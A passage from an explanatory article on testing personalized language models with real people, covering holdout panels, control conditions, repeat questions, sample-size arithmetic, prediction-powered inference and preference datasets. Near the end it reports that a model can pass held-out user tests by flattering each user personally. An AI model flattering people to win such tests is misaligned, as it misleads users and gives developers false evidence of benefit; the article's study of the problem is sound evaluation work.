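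The results of the automatic check, which tests whether the database ends up in the expected state, also differed from people's judgments. Participants considered the conversation successful in 70.6% of the cases that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those that passed. The agent's 63.6% pass rate with real people therefore doesn't measure how often it satisfied them.

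These inflated success rates are compatible with the correct ordering in PRISM-X, because inflating every agent's score equally would not change the ranking. But real people used only one agent, so it is unknown whether the inflation is equal across agents. Simulated customers who volunteer everything would help an agent that is bad at drawing out missing details much more than one that is good at it, so the difference between the two could disappear in simulation.

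## How to build a check with real users

FSPO's human test showed that people preferred the trained model to the untrained one, but it did not show whether the model had adapted to each person. PRISM-X came closer to showing this by including a model tuned on everyone's choices. A developer can combine the two designs and add controls that neither had. The test needs a real-user holdout, which is a set of real people, or their recorded choices, that the developer uses only for testing.

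### Keep people out of training, not just prompts

If Dorota's choices are in the training data, a good result on her new questions shows that the model can serve her, but not that it can serve a new pharmacist. To test that, the developer has to leave some people out of training altogether. These people still supply a few choices for the model to adapt to, and then judge answers to other questions, as FSPO's participants did.

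Some methods can't adapt to a person who wasn't in the training data. The personally tuned model in PRISM-X learned a code for each participant and uses a generic code for anyone else, so a test on new users would measure only how well the generic code works. For a model like this, the developer should hold back each user's later conversations for testing and claim only that the model works for existing users.

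Anything learned from people's choices counts as training, including the criteria for a good answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a model that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. A language model derives about a dozen criteria from people's choices, and a simple statistical model then weights them. The researchers split their participants into five groups. To test on one group, they derived both the criteria and the weights from the other four.

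### Let people judge answers written for them

In the same study, 87 participants judged answers to their own questions. Each ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to summarize their preferences and list 100 recent queries, then added events from the past month. For each query, a language model wrote one answer using nine stored facts about the user, called memories, and one without them. Participants picked the answer they would rather receive.

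Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time, and otherwise rated the two about the same. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal details wherever possible, they preferred the answer with memories 34.6% of the time and the one without 49.3% of the time. Where participants had a strong preference, they chose the personalized answer 45.0% of the time, while a GPT-5.2 judge given the memories chose it 67.2% of the time, so a developer relying on the judge would have drawn the opposite conclusion. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a similar failure with personalized research reports, where four language model judges predicted users' satisfaction no better than always guessing the more common verdict.

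The choice of questions affects the result too. The memory study used 15 of each participant's 100 pairs, favoring those where the memories had changed the answer most. This makes good use of participants' time, but the percentages don't apply to ordinary use, where memories may often change little. A developer who wants to know how often users benefit should draw the questions at random.

### Add controls for the other explanations

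Each part of the design removes a different explanation for the result.

| Control | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Participants who supplied no training data | The model suits only the people it trained on |
| An untrained, generic model | The answers were already this good |
| A model tuned on pooled preferences | Training improved the answers for everyone |
| The same model's answers for another user | Any user's profile would have helped as much |
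| Similar lengths, random order, hidden model names | People picked the longer answer, the first one or a familiar brand |
| Repeated questions | People had no stable preference to detect |
| The training simulator's verdicts on the same answers | The simulated test used different users or questions |

A developer needs to compare the personalized answers with both the pooled model's answers and answers written for another user. If Dorota prefers answers written with her own profile to those written with a student's, the model must be using the profile. But the student's profile may have made the answers worse than generic ones, and so easier to beat. The comparison with the pooled model shows whether using her profile gives her better answers than generic ones, though the two models come from separate training runs and may differ by chance.

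*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of a profile's apparent benefit can come from causes other than personalization. The researchers gave a language model records of a user's past behavior and measured how much these raised the log probability the model assigned to what that user went on to write or choose. The user's own records raised it by 0.041 per token. When the researchers replaced a record with a similar one from a stranger, the gain was still 0.024, more than half as large, presumably because the stranger's record was a useful example of the task. Swapping in a stranger's whole profile reduced the gain to 0.005.

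The size of the effect therefore depends on which stranger the developer picks. A random stranger's record, not matched for content, gave a gain of only 0.012, so personalization looks more valuable against a random stranger than against a similar one. For Dorota, answers written for a student would test whether the model uses her profile at all, while answers written for another night-shift pharmacist would test whether it has learned more about her than her job. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants worked with an AI model that had a randomly assigned profile. Because a random profile can be a close match by chance, the researchers took the useful precaution of measuring how far each assigned profile differed from the participant's own.

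### Repeat some questions

People don't always make the same choice twice, which limits how well any model can predict them. Ten participants in the memory study returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again. They chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% for pairs where they had called it slightly better.

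A perfect predictor could score higher than this self-consistency, which researchers often treat as a ceiling. If every choice is equally likely to be a slip, 68% consistency means that each choice matches the person's usual preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so a model that always predicted the usual preference would be right 80% of the time. If people instead have firm preferences about some pairs and choose at random on the others, the ceiling is 68%. The real ceiling lies somewhere in between. The prediction model in the memory study correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which the researchers describe as approaching the 73.9% consistency. By the same reasoning, the ceiling there could be as high as 85%.

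Repeating comparisons would also have helped explain why FSPO's win rate dropped with people. If the whole drop came from participants choosing at random in 44% of comparisons, they would have repeated only 78% of their choices. If they had repeated 95%, random choice could have lowered the win rate only to about 79%, and the rest of the drop would need another explanation, such as simulator error.

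The second showing should come after a delay, with the answers in reverse order, so that participants can't repeat a choice from memory or by clicking on the left out of habit. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar language models' answers are, used both precautions and added pairs of identical answers to catch inattentive raters. Raters gave identical pairs the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. They reproduced 16 to 19 of 24 repeated ratings exactly, depending on what they were rating. The number of repeats also matters, since with 75 the margin of error on the 68.0% is about 11 percentage points either way.

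### How many people the test needs

Suppose 50 people each judge 11 comparisons and prefer the personalized model 68% of the time. If the 550 verdicts were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 550) = 2.0 percentage points

But one person's verdicts tend to be alike, because someone who enjoys the model's style will keep choosing it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors that allow for such clusters, and found that on one reading test they were three times as large as the usual ones. When each person gives m verdicts with an average correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

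√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 11 verdicts per user and a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of √2, to 2.8 points. The 550 verdicts then give as much precision as 275 independent ones, and the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 74%. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be 4.0 points.

Adding people therefore helps more than adding questions. At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the questions to 22 per person lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 2.5 points, while doubling the number of people lowers it to 2.0. Even asking the same 50 people unlimited questions would only lower it to 2.1.

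The number of people needed also depends on the size of the effect. The following table assumes 11 verdicts per person, a correlation of 0.1, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference from 50% at the 5% significance level.

| True win rate | People needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 36 |
| 55% | about 143 |
| 52% | about 890 |
| 51% | about 3,600 |

Fifty people are enough to establish that a model with a 68% win rate is better than the untrained one, but too few to detect a difference between personal and pooled tuning as small as the PRISM-X estimate. A developer who can afford only a small panel should decide beforehand how large a benefit from personal tuning would matter, and report the confidence interval rather than "no difference".

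These formulas rely on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred data points, and in a clustered test, the number of people matters as well as the number of verdicts. A safer method for a small panel is to resample people at random, keeping each person's verdicts together, and recompute the win rate. Repeating this many times shows how much the win rate varies.

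### Correct many simulated verdicts with a few human ones

A developer who has verdicts from both simulated and real users can combine them with prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. The method averages a large set of machine predictions and corrects that average with a small set of real measurements. Its confidence intervals are valid no matter how inaccurate the predictions are.

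Suppose simulated users prefer the trained model in 82% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 400 comparisons, judged by both simulators and people, the simulators prefer it 81% of the time and people prefer it 67% of the time. The 14-point difference estimates the simulator's average error, and the developer subtracts it from the larger result:

82% + (67% − 81%) = 68%

The human verdicts supply the level, and the 10,000 simulated ones show that the 400 shared comparisons were slightly less favorable to the model than usual. However, the developer could also have reported the 67% from people alone, so the correction is worthwhile only if it reduces the error. Write Y for a human verdict and F for a simulated one, each 1 if the trained model wins and 0 otherwise. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the two variances, where n is the number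 of comparisons judged by both and N the number judged only by simulators:

people alone: Var(Y) / n

corrected: Var(F) / N + Var(Y − F) / n

With a large N, the first term of the corrected variance is tiny. The correction then helps if Y − F varies less than Y does, which requires the correlation between simulated and human verdicts to exceed the standard deviation of F divided by twice that of Y. Here that threshold is 0.392 / (2 × 0.470), or about 0.42, and counting the small first term raises it to 0.43. Below that, the simulated verdicts add more noise than they remove. In this example, at a correlation of 0.42, the simulator and the person agree on about 76% of comparisons, compared with 61% by chance.

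Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the simulated verdicts an adjustable weight λ:

λ × 82% + (67% − λ × 81%)

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulators. The developer estimates the best weight from the shared comparisons. At a correlation of 0.2, the best weight is about 0.23, which gives an estimate of 67.2%. The next table shows the standard errors in percentage points. With people alone, the standard error is 2.35.

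| Correlation between human and simulated verdicts | Full weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 2.35 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.42 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) calculated how many human labels automatic scores can save when comparing two systems. With the best weight and a large simulated set, the share saved is approximately the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.6 therefore saves about 36% of the labels, and a correlation of 0.2 saves about 4%.

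For individual preferences, the lower figure is more realistic. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o put 61% of pairs in the same order as the participant after reading the participant's conversations. If the verdicts are evenly split, this amounts to a correlation of about 0.22. The GPT-5.2 judge's agreement with participants in the memory study amounts to about 0.21. With correlations this low, a developer who needs 400 human verdicts without simulators would need about 380 with them. Wei and Zhu also found small gains when they applied the method to 83 questions from two US surveys. For estimating averages, using conventional prediction models was equivalent to adding 7–12% more respondents, and using language models helped less. The correction therefore protects a developer from a biased simulator, but it doesn't yet greatly reduce the number of people needed.

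The correction also requires both sets of comparisons to come from the same population. If the 10,000 involve invented personas and the 400 involve real participants, the developer would be correcting one group's average with another group's error. A better plan is to collect profiles and questions from many real users, have the simulator judge all the comparisons, and ask a random sample of users for their verdicts. The sample has to be random because people who respond may differ from people who don't. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the chance of having a label depends on what the label would have been, every method gives biased results, including using human labels alone. If people who dislike the answers tend to quit the study, both the 67% and the 68% are too high.

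The simulator must also not have been trained on the human verdicts used for the correction. Song and colleagues found that reusing training data for the correction makes the confidence intervals too narrow. A developer with too few verdicts to set some aside can use a variant from *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which trains the predictor (here, the simulator) on part of the data, uses the rest for the correction, and rotates the parts. The 14-point error applies to only one version of the model. Further training against the simulator can increase the error, so each new version needs new human verdicts.

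### What recorded choices can test

Recorded choices are free to reuse, but datasets with similar names can contain different kinds of judgment. PRISM contains people's ratings of answers to their own prompts. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonalRewardBench, which draws on PRISM. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built the similarly named *Personalized RewardBench*. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments to test how well a language model can imitate one particular annotator.

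| Dataset | Who decided which answer is better | Whose questions | What the developer can hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 participants | Their own | People or conversations |
| PersonalRewardBench | 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants | Their own | People, already split |
| Personalized RewardBench | The instructions given to Gemini 3 Flash | Real users' | Questions, one per user |
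| PersonaJudge's data | 32 trained annotators | Other people's | Each annotator's later items |

PersonalRewardBench is the closest to a ready-made holdout. Its labels are real choices, and it assigns about half of the users to the test set. But language models helped decide which choices to include. GPT-4o-mini rated how much room each question left for personalization, and Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five language model judges strongly disagreed. This filtering removes easy cases, but it also means that accuracy on the benchmark doesn't apply to users' choices in general. With no information about the user, Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted 54.4% of the benchmark's PRISM choices. The best of the prompts Ryan and colleagues built from a user's earlier choices raised this to 57.8%.

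The users in Personalized RewardBench never judged the answers. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to satisfy a list of the user's personal criteria and another to avoid them, and the dataset marks the first as preferred, much as PERSONA does with GPT-4's rewrites. Five annotators confirmed that the preferred answers met the criteria. They also rated those answers 0.4 to 0.7 points out of 5 higher for helpfulness, so the pairs differ in general quality as well as personal fit. That may be partly why models with no access to the user's profile could pick the preferred answer up to 76% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash itself had the highest accuracy in all three subject areas. It may be the best judge, but the results don't rule out an advantage from having written the answers.

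He and colleagues did record people's own opinions and allowed "neutral" as an answer. Each annotator gave 100 judgments per task, and most did only one of the two tasks. They judged the helpfulness or harmlessness of existing replies to other people's messages, so the data shows how a person applies a standard, not what that person would want from an assistant. The data is still a good test for simulators. Giving the simulator examples of an annotator's past judgments, sometimes with the annotator's spoken reasons, improved its accuracy by up to 9.9 points. Annotators who often chose "neutral" or disagreed with the consensus were the hardest to simulate. The second group matters because a personalized model is supposed to help people whose tastes differ from the consensus.

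None of these datasets can directly score what a new model writes, because the recorded choices cover only older answers. PRISM's answers, for example, came from 2023 models that were told to stay under 50 words. Checking whether a new model assigns a higher probability to the answer a person chose tests whether it can recognize a preferred answer, not whether it can write one. A reward model trained on the recorded choices could score the new answers, but the evaluation would then depend on a simulator again.

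Recorded choices are most useful for rejecting a bad simulator before training begins. A developer can then screen trained models with a cross-simulator test, which needs no live users, and run live tests only on the few that pass.

### Objections to testing with people

A check with real users need not be expensive. Participants in the memory study earned $14 an hour for a session of about half an hour, or about $7 each. At that rate, paying the 143 people needed to detect a 55% win rate would cost about $1,000, before platform fees and the researchers' time. Paying the 3,600 people needed to detect a 51% win rate would cost about $25,000, but a developer may not care about a benefit that small. The developer should recruit extra people because some data will be unusable. In the memory study, 151 of the 972 main judgments were discarded because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs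 and similar problems.

Poor repeatability is harder to fix. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark in which experts judged models on executive decisions, acknowledges that a second group of evaluators would produce different numbers and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. Including the same open-weight model in every round partly solves this, because each new panel can compare the new model with that fixed reference. If each panel also compares the reference with a second old model, a change in that result reveals a difference between panels. Clustered standard errors already include the variation expected from drawing different people from the same population.

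A panel may also be unrepresentative. PRISM's participants are disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking, and the memory study could recruit only people who already used ChatGPT. This limits what a developer can claim about other users, and weighting the results can correct only for differences the developer has measured. Simulated users have the same problem, because the simulated preferences also come from an unrepresentative mixture of people, and nobody knows what that mixture is. For a product meant for hospital pharmacists, 50 pharmacists are a better panel than 500 people from the general public.

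A holdout also becomes less reliable with reuse. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model that all have a true win rate of 68%. With a standard error of 2.8 points and independent errors, the top scorer will appear to win about 73% of the time by luck. Picking that version and reporting its score is a form of double dipping. The developer can avoid this by choosing a version with one panel and reporting the result from another, whose verdicts the developer has never seen. If the developer later trains on a panel's verdicts, those people are no longer a holdout, and the next test needs new people.

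The hardest objection to checking with real users is that people may prefer answers that are bad for them. PRISM-X participants gave higher ratings to flattery in short sessions, so a model can pass a test on held-out real users by flattering each one in a personal way. The choice of measure also changes the result. When Kirk and colleagues compared ways of identifying a participant's favorite model, ratings and stated willingness to pay agreed 72.3% of the time. Stated preferences and behavior, such as which model the participant talked to most, agreed only 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

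A developer should therefore choose the main measure before collecting any data, and add at least one that flattery can't easily improve. The study of image requests by Pranav and colleagues measured how closely the result matched a photograph. For Dorota's question about sleep, the developer could ask her two weeks later whether she had tried the advice and how she was sleeping.
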